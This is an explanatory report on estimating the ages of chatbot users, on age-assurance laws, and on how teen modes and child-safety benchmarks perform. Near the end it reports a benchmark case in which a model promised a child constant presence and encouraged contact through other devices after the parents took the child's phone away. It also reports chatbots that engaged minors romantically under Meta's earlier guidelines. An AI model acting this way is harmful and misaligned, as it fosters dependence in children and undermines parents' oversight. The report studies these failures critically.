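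The models also contradicted themselves, classifying the same speaker as both under 13 and over 18 in 264 of 8,340 pairs of answers (3.2%). On the spontaneous clips of younger children, Nemotron's yes-or-no answers put the speaker over 13 in 39.5% of cases, but its numerical estimates did so in only 8.9%. A product that uses only one of these questions would not reveal the disagreement.

A developer can therefore choose a good model and still deploy a useless check. Stewart and colleagues recommend testing the whole process from recording to answer, noting the software versions and date, and repeating the test on a schedule. They also tried counting a child as 13 or over only when both the yes-or-no answer and the numerical estimate indicated it. This cut the error rate to below 3% in 10 of the 12 combinations.

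One service had also stored the children's recordings by default. Nothing in its responses indicated this, and the researchers learned of it only by inspecting the platform. They then had the files deleted. A company that sends children's voices to an outside supplier would have to make similar checks.

### Repeated checks and missing answers

An error rate per answer can greatly understate the number of children affected. In the test with nine sound conditions, Gemini wrongly judged the speaker to be over 13 in 6.1% of its answers. The researchers asked about each child 27 times, three times in each condition, and Gemini was wrong at least once for 19 of the 28 children (67.9%).

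If the errors had been independent, the chance of a child avoiding all of them would have been 0.939 to the 27th power, or about 18%, so about 82% of the children would have had at least one wrong answer. The actual figure is lower because the errors clustered, with several for some children's voices and none for others.

Taking the majority of Gemini's answers would have removed the problem in this test, because there was no child it misjudged more often than not. On the six-second classroom clips, however, the three models misjudged between 12% and 38% of children in most of their answers. Combining answers helps with random errors but does little for a child whose voice a model consistently judges too old.

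A product also needs a rule for when the model gives no usable answer about a user's age. It can fail safe, by treating the user as a child, or fail open, by treating the user as an adult. Such cases can be common. Of the researchers' 750 attempts with GPT-4o Audio Preview, 491 ended in refusals, technical errors or unclear replies. The model's 42.5% error rate covers only the 259 usable answers, of which 110 were wrong.

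| Treatment of missing answers | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 110 of 259 | 42.5% |
| Fail safe | 110 of 750 | 14.7% |
| Fail open | 601 of 750 | 80.1% |

For gpt-audio, which answered nothing, the error rate would be 0% if the product failed safe and 100% if it failed open. Neither figure measures the ability to tell a child from an adult. The fail-safe rate is 0% only because the test included no adults, and the same product would treat every adult user as a child.

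### Inferring age from the conversation

In a typed conversation, users may hint at their age by mentioning a school timetable, a curfew or a mortgage. In *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications built a system that uses such clues to judge whether someone is under 18. It relied on the dialogue, without account details.

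A clue about age is useful only if it describes the user as they are now. A mother may ask about her son's exam, a man may remember his own, and anyone may paste in a story about a schoolgirl. The system links each clue to a person before counting it, and must support any direct evidence with a short passage from the current conversation. A current school assignment or a settled adult responsibility counts most. Weaker clues, such as emotional language or conflict with parents, count only if several agree and nothing stronger contradicts them. The system also looks up to three similar dialogues to check its reasoning, but it may not treat details from them as facts about the user.

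Zhang and colleagues treat deciding whether to infer a user's age as a separate step from inferring it. Profiling everyone would intrude on people needlessly, while waiting for an explicit request would miss minors who need protection. Under their rule, one school-related word or one mention of family is not enough to justify an inference, but several consistent clues can be. They tested the rule on 192 requests. After its wording was revised, the system started an inference in 86.1% of the cases that justified one, up from 71.5%. The share of its inferences that were justified fell slightly, from 83.1% to 82.3%.

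For the main test, they built 8,328 synthetic Chinese dialogues, some based on anonymised requests for emotional support and others on school textbooks or adult exam syllabuses. The adults were deliberately hard to tell from minors, because many had similar worries or were also studying. The final 1,665 test dialogues, half of them from minors, contained no direct statement of age or school stage. The table compares the full system with a detailed prompt given to the same Gemini model. The false-positive rates were calculated from the other results.

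| Measure | Direct prompt | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (minors identified) | 88.2% | 90.4% |
| Predictive value ("minor" judgements that were right) | 83.2% | 93.6% |
| False-positive rate (adults judged to be minors) | 17.9% | 6.2% |
| F1 score | 0.856 | 0.920 |
| Average precision | 0.882 | 0.957 |

The F1 score, which combines sensitivity and predictive value, rose by 6.4 percentage points. Average precision, which summarises how well the system ranks minors above adults across thresholds, rose by 7.6 points. Most of the improvement came from misclassifying fewer adults. The full system mistook adults for minors about a third as often, but it still missed nearly one minor in ten.

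The system's "minor" judgements would be correct less often in a product with fewer minors. If one user in ten were a minor and the error rates stayed the same, about 62% of those judgements would be correct, and the rest would restrict adults.

Some dialogues are hard for people as well as for the system. On 40 dialogues weighted towards difficult cases, the system scored 60%, 65% and 77.5% in three runs, while 50 adult volunteers averaged 73%. Excluding ties, the volunteers' majority answer was right in 87% of the dialogues. Real conversations could be harder still, because invented ones may contain clearer clues than real users leave. Zhang and colleagues say the system's output should not trigger serious automated action by itself, and that uncertain cases should have human review and a way to appeal.

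The system labelled a user an adult when the evidence was insufficient. The paper notes that this label does not verify that the user is an adult, and that a real product could ask for clarification or apply a more cautious rule.

### OpenAI's age prediction

OpenAI introduced age prediction in January 2026. Its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals as how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time, and the age the user gave. The current help page adds the general topics of conversation. If the system has too little information or its prediction is uncertain, it defaults to the safer experience.

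OpenAI's age prediction system can overrule the date of birth a user entered, and its prediction can change. Someone who has used the adult version for months may get an email saying that the account now has teen protections. They can keep those protections or prove their age through Persona, usually with a live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country. If they prove they are 18 or older, they return to the adult version and OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account.

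Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* notes that this appeal depends on conventional biometric verification. Users can therefore trade one loss of privacy for another, since showing Persona their face or a document once ends the ongoing analysis of their habits to estimate their age.

OpenAI published no error rates in its January announcement, on the help page or in its August announcement of ChatGPT for Teens. The best available figure is from a Wall Street Journal report that the system at one point mistook about 12% of minors for adults, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof.

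The same report put the number of under-18s using ChatGPT at about 100 million a week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. At an error rate of 12%, about 12 million minors would not get the teen protections. OpenAI may have improved the system since then.

The 12% figure also doesn't measure how many adults the system takes for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were put in teen mode and objected to proving their age, but complaints don't show how often this happens. They also tend to reveal only this kind of error, because an adult who loses features has a reason to complain, while a teen with an adult account may not notice anything wrong. Even a parent who notices can't correct the error, because only the teen can complete the age check, according to OpenAI's *What changes when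 a ChatGPT user turns 18*.

OpenAI predicts a user's age repeatedly, so the overall error rate also depends on how it combines the predictions. If one "under 18" result were enough to move an account, mistakes about adults would accumulate over time, much as Gemini's mistakes about children did over 27 questions. Requiring several consistent results would reduce those mistakes but leave some teens unprotected for longer.

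### Other developers

Google uses a similar method. In July 2025 it announced that it would estimate the ages of some American account holders from information such as their searches and the kinds of YouTube videos they watched. People use the same accounts to sign in to Gemini. An adult whom Google mistakes for a minor can appeal with an identity document or a selfie. Google can examine years of activity on some accounts, which may improve its estimates but also makes the analysis more intrusive.

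Meta has used AI since 2025 to look for teenagers whose Instagram accounts list an adult's age, and announced further AI-based measures in May 2026. Meta can use social evidence that a chatbot company usually lacks, such as friends' birthday messages.

Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be at least 18. In December 2025 it said that software flagged conversations in which users said they were minors, so that the company could review and disable their accounts. It also said it was developing software to detect subtler signs that a user is a minor. Mistaking an adult for a minor does more harm under this policy than under OpenAI's, because the adult could lose the account altogether. A correctly identified teen also loses access, and may move to an assistant with weaker protections.

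These announcements did not include error rates, so outsiders can compare the companies' methods but not their accuracy.

### Where to set the threshold

Many age-estimation systems produce a score, and the developer decides what score is high enough to treat someone as a minor. Lowering that threshold protects more teens but restricts more adults, without improving the model. OpenAI could quickly reduce the 12% figure this way. The share of minors a system catches therefore means little without the share of adults it wrongly restricts at the same threshold.

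Adults greatly outnumber minors, so the same error rate affects many more adults. If an assistant had a billion weekly users, including 100 million minors, and misjudged 5% of each group, it would leave 5 million minors without protection and restrict 45 million adults. A company that responded mainly to complaints would be under pressure to raise the threshold for classifying users as minors, and would then miss more teens.

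An adult wrongly treated as a minor can often correct the error in a few minutes with a camera or an identity document, while a teen wrongly treated as an adult may never learn of the error. This is a good argument for treating users whose age is uncertain as minors, provided the teen version remains useful and appeals are easy. The argument is weaker for adults at risk. Someone with a learning disability may find the appeal confusing, and a request for a photograph may frighten someone with paranoid delusions. If the teen version withholds information they need, they could lose help at a bad moment.

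Developers should also report errors separately for different ages. Mistaking a 17-year-old for an adult a month before she turns 18 matters much less than mistaking an 11-year-old for one, but a single error rate for minors counts both equally. OpenAI says its system estimates whether someone is under 18, so a nine-year-old whom it correctly identifies as a minor may still be placed in a product designed for teenagers.

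## What age-assurance law requires of assistants

Until recently, AI companies mostly decided for themselves how hard to look for minors among their users. Legislators now make part of that decision. Older laws give a company special duties once it knows that a user is a minor, while newer ones require it to establish each user's age or protect everyone as if they were minors.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a US federal law passed in 1998, requires a service to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13, but only if the service is aimed at children or the company actually knows the child's age. COPPA covers general-purpose assistants on the same terms. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle federal charges that it had, among other things, kept children's Alexa recordings indefinitely.

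This approach gives companies a reason not to check users' ages carefully. If a ten-year-old types in an adult's birth date, the company can say it did not know, and a more careful check would only add to its duties. Checking also creates a legal problem, because a company that photographs a child to estimate her age has collected her data without a parent's consent. In February 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces COPPA, said it would not act against companies that collect data solely to establish age, if they meet certain conditions.

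### California's two laws

California's first chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions, whether or not its developer designed it for companionship (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude that this definition probably includes some general-purpose chatbots. Their law firm, ZwillGen, notes that the exemptions for video games and smart speakers apply only to products that avoid emotional subjects. A scripted smart speaker would be exempt, but one that runs on a language model and remembers its user might not be.

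Earlier in 2025, New York had passed a law on AI companions that required companies to look for signs of suicidal thoughts (WSHU, 2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes the law's definition of AI companions as slightly narrower because it also refers to whether a chatbot can retain a user's history or start conversations unprompted.

SB 243 requires operators, the companies that offer chatbots, to have a protocol for suicide and self-harm that protects users of every age. Its other main duties apply only when an operator "knows" that a user is a minor. The operator must then tell the user that they are talking to AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexual images or encouraging the user to engage in sexual conduct.

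Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that year. It would have barred companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or engage in sexual conversation. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), Common Sense Media, which had sponsored the vetoed bill, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure, but they dropped it after child-safety groups objected to bypassing the legislature. SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, then incorporated parts of the measure's framework, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026.

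Under Adam's Law an operator can no longer rely on not knowing. It has two options:

1. **Determine each user's age.** When someone downloads and opens an app, the operator requests an age signal from the phone's operating system or the app store. The signal places the user in one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. Where no signal is available, as in a web browser, the operator must reasonably determine that the user is not a minor.
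2. **Protect everyone.** The operator gives all users the protections for minors. It can unlock the settings reserved for parents only if it actually knows that the user is an adult.

Eichen and Leong expect the standard for browsers to come from regulations that California's attorney general proposed in May 2026 under a separate social media law. The draft regulations accept facial age estimation, identity documents and cryptographic proofs of age, but reject self-declaration. For apps, however, the signal is based on the age someone entered when setting up the phone, which California does not require the phone's maker to verify. If a child lied during setup, the assistant would receive a false age from a source the law requires it to use.

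An operator that excludes minors only has to establish users' ages and publish a description of how it does so. One that admits them has many more duties under the statute, which is reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, the operator must assess the risks of physical, financial and severe psychological harm to minors, invasion of privacy, and unlawful discrimination. It must document how it reduces any risks it finds and, if it relied entirely on public benchmarks, explain why.

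The default settings for minors turn off push notifications and memory of earlier conversations, with some flexibility on memory for those aged 16 and over. They also limit use to one hour at a stretch and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. The operator must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating romance, flattering the user excessively or discouraging a minor from telling an appropriate adult about a safety concern. Another clause protects age-appropriate information about abuse and neglect, which should make operators less likely to block the subject entirely.

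The crisis protocol must refer minors to a suicide hotline or similar service. When the operator judges that a minor is in real and immediate danger of suicide or self-harm, it must either offer a direct connection to a crisis line or alert a linked parent, unless alerting the parent would put the minor at risk of serious harm.

Operators must have an outside auditor check their compliance by 1 January 2029 and every two years after that. The public will see only a high-level summary. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032, an exemption that may cover some small, high-risk companion services. The auditor examines whether the company has adopted and followed suitable policies, so passing the audit will not show that minors came to less harm. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one,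 and families can sue over actual harm.

Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, but its main duties do not begin until 1 July. The statute does not delay that deletion, so California appears to have left a six-month gap in which neither the old break reminders nor the new limits apply. The crisis protocol for all users continues throughout.

### New York's banned features

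New York's law of 28 October 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, regulates the chatbot's behaviour more directly. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists 12 "unsafe" features, including outputs that suggest the chatbot has human emotions, flatter the user, claim a personal relationship with them, or encourage secrecy. The law covers any generative AI system with a text or voice interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", which plainly includes ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier draft also covered homework tutors and accessibility tools. The final version exempts customer service, research and technical tools, but only if they cannot respond on other subjects.

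The law defines a protected minor as someone the operator actually knows to be under 18, which resembles the older approach. But an operator may offer the banned features only if the user is not a known minor and it has used an approved method to establish that, so failing to ask is no defence. Until detailed rules take effect, the operator must offer more than one reasonable method, and at least one must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator. It can accept a user's word only when the user claims to be a minor. It must delete the information immediately after the check unless another law requires keeping it.

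Some of the bans could hinder safeguarding. A chatbot may not use personal or health information that a minor shared more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. This prevents a company from building a profile of an unhappy teenager, but it may also stop the assistant from connecting a remark about an angry stepfather on Monday with one about a sore arm on Thursday. Another provision bans unsolicited questions about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct response. If a girl mentions her sore arm while getting help with homework, it is good practice to ask whether she feels safe at home, but a cautious lawyer might advise against the question because of this ban.

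In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum says several of the ban's categories are so loosely worded that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. Because each violation carries a penalty of up to $25,000, some companies may make their assistants colder to avoid legal disputes.

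### Colorado's mixture

Colorado combines the two approaches. The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) describes a law that requires operators to estimate every user's age from 1 January 2027. Most of the protections for minors apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor. They include measures against sexual content and simulated emotional dependence, and a ban on rewards meant to encourage use. The law covers publicly available AI that primarily simulates human conversation, and Seyfarth, a law firm, reads it as aimed at general-purpose services. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026) adds that operators must report on their suicide protocols every year from July 2027.

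Draft rules from the Colorado Attorney General (2026) would make it harder for operators to claim they did not know a user was a minor. Operators could not treat someone as an adult on the basis of an inconclusive age check, and they would have to reassess a user's age when new evidence appeared, including in conversation. Repeatedly ignoring a user's references to high school could count against an operator, as could a sign-up form that automatically filled in an adult's birth date.

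Colorado's draft rules set no maximum error rate. They would require accuracy "in line with industry standard rates", so a poor system could comply if the whole industry performs poorly. OpenAI said its system met industry standards, although it reportedly missed about 12% of minors. Public comments were open until 26 October 2026, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, and the final rules may differ.

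Twelve states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law by July 2026, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Eichen and Leong note that under many of these laws, protections for minors still depend on what the operator knows or has reason to know.

### Britain, the European Union and Australia

Other countries have mostly regulated chatbots through laws written for social media and search engines, so their coverage is patchier. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 applies to search services, providers of pornography and services where users share content with each other. In 2024 the regulator, Ofcom, said that a chatbot falls under the Act if it searches several websites or lets users share what it generates. A chatbot that does neither and talks with one person at a time can fall outside the Act.

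Since 25 July 2025, the UK's Online Safety Act has required "highly effective" age checks on pornography services and on content-sharing services that allow material promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Ofcom does not accept self-declared ages. Search services have a looser duty to reduce the risk that children encounter such material, so an assistant with web search does not automatically have to check everyone's age. In February 2026 the government announced that it would bring all chatbot providers under the Act's rules on illegal content, but much of what endangers a lonely teenager is legal and so falls outside those rules.

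The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms open to minors to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. The Act defines a platform as a service that spreads users' content to the public, which a private conversation with an assistant does not do. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat self-declaration of age as inadequate and recommend strict age verification for pornography and gambling. They also recommend that platforms not switch on AI chatbots automatically for minors. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge compliance. Very large search engines have separate duties to assess risks to minors. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, far above the 45 million threshold for a very large search engine.

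Australia's industry codes, enforceable by the eSafety Commissioner, have applied to AI services, including chatbots, since 9 March 2026. Services with a high risk of producing sexual material, or material that encourages self-harm or disordered eating, must check users' ages or otherwise keep that material from minors. Shortly before the deadline, a Reuters review of 50 popular text-based AI products found that 30 had taken no visible steps to comply. The larger assistants were better prepared than the small companion services. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, in force since 10 December 2025, does not cover stand-alone assistants.

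| Law | What triggers the main duties | Are general-purpose assistants covered? | Main start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPPA | Aiming at under-13s, or knowing a user is one | Yes, on those terms | 2000 |
| California SB 243 | Knowing a user is a minor | Probably | January 2026 |
| Adam's Law | Offering a companion chatbot | Probably | July 2027 |
| New York | Offering any of 12 features | Yes | January 2027 |
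| Colorado | Offering conversational AI, then knowing a user is a minor | Yes | January 2027 |
| UK Online Safety Act | Likely use by children | If they search the web or let users share content | July 2025 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Running a platform open to minors | Only partly | February 2024 |
| Australian codes | Risk of producing restricted material | Yes, according to risk | March 2026 |

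Age laws do little for adults at risk, who pass the check. The EU's AI Act protects some of them. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if this materially distorts their behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies without an age check or diagnosis. It would clearly cover a chatbot that pressed people with dementia to hand over their savings. Ordinary sycophancy is harder to bring under the ban, because someone would have to show both exploitation and significant harm. The Commission also interprets disability as a long-term impairment in its guidance, so the ban may not protect a recently bereaved man whose judgement is poor for a few months.

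### What age checks have changed so far

Most evidence on the effects of age-check laws comes from pornography sites and social media. Pornhub introduced checks in Britain, and its visits fell by 47% in about two weeks after the legal duty to check ages began, according to the analytics firm Similarweb. The Washington Post examined the 90 most visited pornography sites in Britain and found 14 without checks. Traffic to all 14 had risen sharply.

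A study by David Lang, Zeve Sanderson and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in the United States. They compared internet searches in states that had introduced age checks for pornography with a weighted combination of states that had not. Three months after the laws took effect, searches for the largest site that complied were down 51%, while searches for the largest site that did not comply were up 48%. Searches for tools to get around the checks rose by 24%. The comparison makes a national trend an unlikely explanation for the shift.

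None of these figures measures what children saw. Traffic and search data combine all ages, and an adult who doesn't want to show a document may leave for another site too. The laws may have kept many young children from stumbling on pornography while moving determined teenagers to worse sites, but the totals would look much the same either way.

In Australia, platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts within weeks of the social media ban, but some of those accounts were no longer in use, and one child can have several. When the eSafety Commissioner surveyed parents in early 2026, about seven in ten of those whose children had used the main platforms before the ban said their children still had accounts. The government has commissioned a study that will follow several thousand young people for at least two years, which should give better evidence on their wellbeing.

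Assistants may not follow the same pattern. Users can easily switch from one pornography site to another, but a teenager may be attached to an assistant that school friends use and that helps with homework. Still, if a company excludes minors or gives them a version they dislike, some will probably move to services that ignore the law. A law that covers all assistants but that regulators enforce only against the largest could push the most vulnerable users towards the least careful companies.

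### The dispute over age checks

The most common objection to age assurance is privacy. A company has to check every user to find the minors, and the images it collects attract thieves, as the breach at Discord's contractor showed. New York requires companies to delete the data they collect. Colorado's draft also accepts zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets users prove they are over 18 without revealing anything else. These measures work well for documents and selfies, which a company can delete soon after checking them, but poorly for the continuing analysis of conversations. Colorado's draft would limit data collection while also requiring companies to watch for new signs of age in what users write, such as repeated mentions of tenth grade, which they can't do without examining users' messages.

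Adults also have a right to read and speak without identifying themselves. Someone asking an assistant about an abortion, a debt or an abusive husband may give up if they have to show their face first. NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet companies, raised concerns about privacy and free expression in its comments to Colorado. Supporters of age checks can cite *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, a 2025 decision in which the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify ages. The Court held that the burden on adults was incidental to keeping minors from material they have no right to see.

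That reasoning is harder to apply to an assistant, because most of what it discusses is lawful for minors too. California lets companies avoid identifying anyone, but adults would then get the version for minors, with its two-hour daily limit. Colorado's law, by its terms, does not authorise content moderation that conflicts with the US Constitution, which leaves the question to the courts. The courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat it as protected speech at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI.

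Document checks also exclude people who have no documents. Millions of American adults lack a current photo ID, and they are more likely to be poor, old or disabled, so the group overlaps with adults at risk. Colorado's draft would prevent companies from making government identification the only option. New York's law is slightly weaker because it also accepts an identity check that keeps the user anonymous to the operator, which doesn't help someone without documents. Alternatives to identification help, but the usual one, facial age estimation, often can't distinguish people in their early twenties from minors. A 19-year-old without photo ID could fail the facial check and be unable to take the document check.

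Some critics would rather give parents better tools than check everyone's age. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose funders include large technology companies, Ambrose (2026) proposes a "child flag" that parents could switch on once for each device. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content when it is on. Chatbots would not have to collect any more personal data, adults would notice no difference, and each family could choose its own limits. Beyond parental controls, Ambrose also supports specific rules for conversations about suicide.

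California's age signal works similarly: the age is entered once, and each app receives only an age bracket. The main disagreement is over what happens when nobody has set a flag or entered an age. Under ITIF's proposal, the assistant would assume that a device without a flag belongs to an adult. Under Adam's Law, the company must find out whether the user is a minor or apply the protections anyway. The flag would work well for children whose parents are attentive and confident with technology, but it would help least when parents are overwhelmed, absent or the source of the danger, and for the many younger children who use AI on a shared family device.

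## Restricted modes for minors and how they perform

A restricted mode is usually the ordinary assistant with extra rules and limits. ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026, uses the same app and models as the adult version, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). OpenAI adds instructions, filters, settings and some new features to accounts it knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds.

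### The layers of a restricted mode

If a 14-year-old asks an assistant for a diet to lose weight fast, her age can change the answer at several points.

The developer may have trained the model to answer teenagers differently. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on the models that became ChatGPT's defaults on 6 August, describes extra training data meant to stop the model from playing romantic roles with teens, encouraging age-restricted challenges or acting as a substitute for real relationships. OpenAI also sets stricter limits for teens on eating disorders, sexual content and age-restricted goods. Training can make good answers more likely even for requests that no specific rule covers, but it doesn't guarantee them.

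A model can apply rules for teenagers only if something indicates that the user is one. Usually, the company adds a hidden instruction to the conversation stating the user's age or how to treat them. The model may also pick up clues from what the user writes, but these can conflict with the instruction because a separate system classifies the account. As a result, ChatGPT could acknowledge that a tester was 13 while the account stayed in the adult version.

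Filters are separate programs that check messages and block or hide some of them. OpenAI filters graphic erotic text for everyone and applies tighter limits on sexual content and gore to users it believes are minors. A filter can catch an explicit reply that the model should not have produced, but it is less useful against a relationship that develops through innocent-looking remarks. In the Institute's tests, ChatGPT for Teens refused a request for a kiss but played along when testers addressed it as a jealous partner would.

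The "Reduce sensitive content" setting is on by default in ChatGPT for Teens, and teens can't turn it off. OpenAI also added reminders not to upload private images and an introduction to the safety features.

### OpenAI's rules for under-18s

In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how it intends its models to behave. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments: ChatGPT should put teen safety first even when that conflicts with other goals, encourage support from people offline, treat teens neither as small children nor as adults, and be open about what to expect. It should also take extra care with self-harm, sexual or romantic roleplay, explicit content, dangerous activities, drugs, body image, and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour.

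The American Psychological Association, which reviewed an early draft, encouraged developers to be more protective of younger users. ChatGPT for Teens doesn't appear to protect younger teens more than older ones. The Youth AI Safety Institute detected no meaningful difference in language, complexity or subjects between accounts registered to 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds.

The August 2026 version of the principles goes further on relationships. ChatGPT should not suggest that it has personal feelings for a teen, claim to be conscious or imply that it has a body. It should also refuse first-person sexual or violent roleplay, even if it isn't graphic. But a teen can make its style friendlier, warmer and more enthusiastic. Writing for the Institute on launch day, Torney and Radesky pointed out in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that a warm, customisable voice may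 affect a teenager emotionally whatever the model says about itself. The Institute later left the style settings out of its tests, so the question remains open.

### Google, Meta, Anthropic and Character.AI

Google lets teenagers use Gemini with extra protections, and in May 2025 it began opening Gemini to under-13s whose parents manage their accounts. The other large assistants officially exclude under-13s. That September, Common Sense Media rated Gemini's under-13 and teen versions "High Risk" and concluded that both were essentially the adult product with some safety features added. ChatGPT for Teens is also essentially an adult product with added protections. Adapting the adult product is cheaper than building one for children, and young users benefit from each improvement to the main model, but each new model may also interfere with the protections.

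Meta has relied more on blocking topics. In August 2025 Reuters revealed internal guidelines that had allowed Meta's chatbots to have romantic or "sensual" conversations with minors. Meta removed those passages and said it would train its AI not to talk to teens about self-harm, suicide, disordered eating or romance, and to direct them to expert resources instead. In January 2026 it announced that it would pause teens' access to its AI characters, which have invented personalities, but keep its general assistant available to them.

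Anthropic allows only adults to use its Claude app. Character.AI had allowed teenagers, but in November 2025 it ended open-ended chat for under-18s and offered them other features, such as making stories and videos. This was a more drastic step than it would be for a general-purpose assistant, because conversation with characters was Character.AI's main product. Excluding minors avoids the difficulty of responding safely to a troubled 15-year-old, provided the company correctly identifies her as a minor and she doesn't switch to a less safe service.

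The best comparison of these companies' assistants comes from Common Sense Media (2025), which worked with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab to test how chatbots responded to signs of mental illness and published the results in November 2025. According to Harrison Dupré's *Fundamentally Unsafe*, the testers used teen accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI and Claude, and found that performance fell sharply in longer conversations. All four missed clues that a clinician would have connected. In examples from *Teens Are Turning to AI for Support*, Gemini's teen version encouraged a tester who claimed to own a crystal ball that predicted the future, and Meta AI recognised signs of an eating disorder but dropped the concern when the tester blamed an upset stomach. The tests are now a year old and all the companies have since released new models, so the results are a poor guide to which assistant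 is safest today.

### Whether models adapt to a child

Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, measured how much a model's answers improve when it has evidence that it is talking to a child. Their test, KIDBench, contains 500 questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask, on subjects from bullying to bodies. Each question comes in three forms:

- With no clue, the question could come from anyone, such as whether it is all right to lie to make someone happy.
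- With an implicit clue, the same question mentions a school friend's funny-looking drawing.
- With a stated age, the question has no clue, but a hidden instruction tells the model that it is responding to a child aged 7 to 11.

Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as safety, suitable language, emotional support and sensible limits. An implicit clue to the user's age raised the scores of all 13 models tested, by 8.6% to 46.8%, and stating the age raised them by a further 9.9% to 30.4%. On average, clues alone produced slightly more than half of the total improvement. A nine-year-old on a parent's account may therefore get some of the benefit of a child's account, but only if she gives a clue to her age, such as by mentioning school.

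The most common fault behind the low scores without an age clue, found in 88% of those answers, was that they did not suit a child's stage of development. Pitching an answer at adults is correct when most users are adults, so this figure mainly measures how much the answers depend on the age label. Other faults are harder to excuse. Arif and colleagues looked separately at 65 answers to questions in which a parent or relative might be causing the harm. About a quarter recommended a parent or relative without qualification, and only 31% clearly suggested an adult outside the situation. Advice to "talk to your parents" could be dangerous for the girl whose stepfather gets angry about her fractions.

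Arif and colleagues also had a model play a child who asks five questions in a row. The assistants' answers often got worse as the conversation went on, by as much as 0.96 points from the first answer to the worst later one. This was mainly because they gave more generic refusals and became less warm, not because they produced more harmful content. Stronger models were steadier. Stating the child's age raised scores throughout but did not significantly slow the decline. A child who keeps asking questions may therefore find a weaker assistant less helpful at the point when an adult would start to wonder why the child was asking.

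These results come from models without the filters and settings of a finished product, and the commercial models were mostly small, cheap ones. Nobody checked the main scores directly against experts' scores. Human raters found only 70% of the simulated child's questions clearly childlike.

### When the child is the user in CAREBench

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau et al., 2026) tested seven models on 500 prompts involving risks to children. Most of the categories concern people who want an AI system's help to harm a child, so the overall failure rates, from 2.3% to 58.0%, are a poor guide to how a model treats young users. Four categories have a child as the user, and they cover treating AI as a person, depending on it emotionally, using it as a therapist, and talking to it while showing signs of serious mental illness.

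The models' results in these categories differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave unacceptable answers to 7% of prompts about AI as a person, 17% about emotional dependence and 7% about serious mental illness. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the figures were 56%, 44% and 39%. Even Fable 5 failed on 26% of the prompts in which a young user wanted a therapist. The worst answers were warm in tone. For example, when a user wrote that their parents had taken away their phone because of an AI friend, Kimi K2, a Chinese model, promised always to be there and encouraged the user to keep in touch through other devices.

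Three language models graded the answers, with Claude Opus 4.6 given 70% of the weight. Anthropic's models also scored best, so the graders may have favoured a familiar style. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues chose the weights to match human judgements, and the panel agreed with parents about as often as parents agreed with each other. However, that comparison covered only answers labelled by parents, and a clinical psychologist labelled three of the four categories in which the child is the user.

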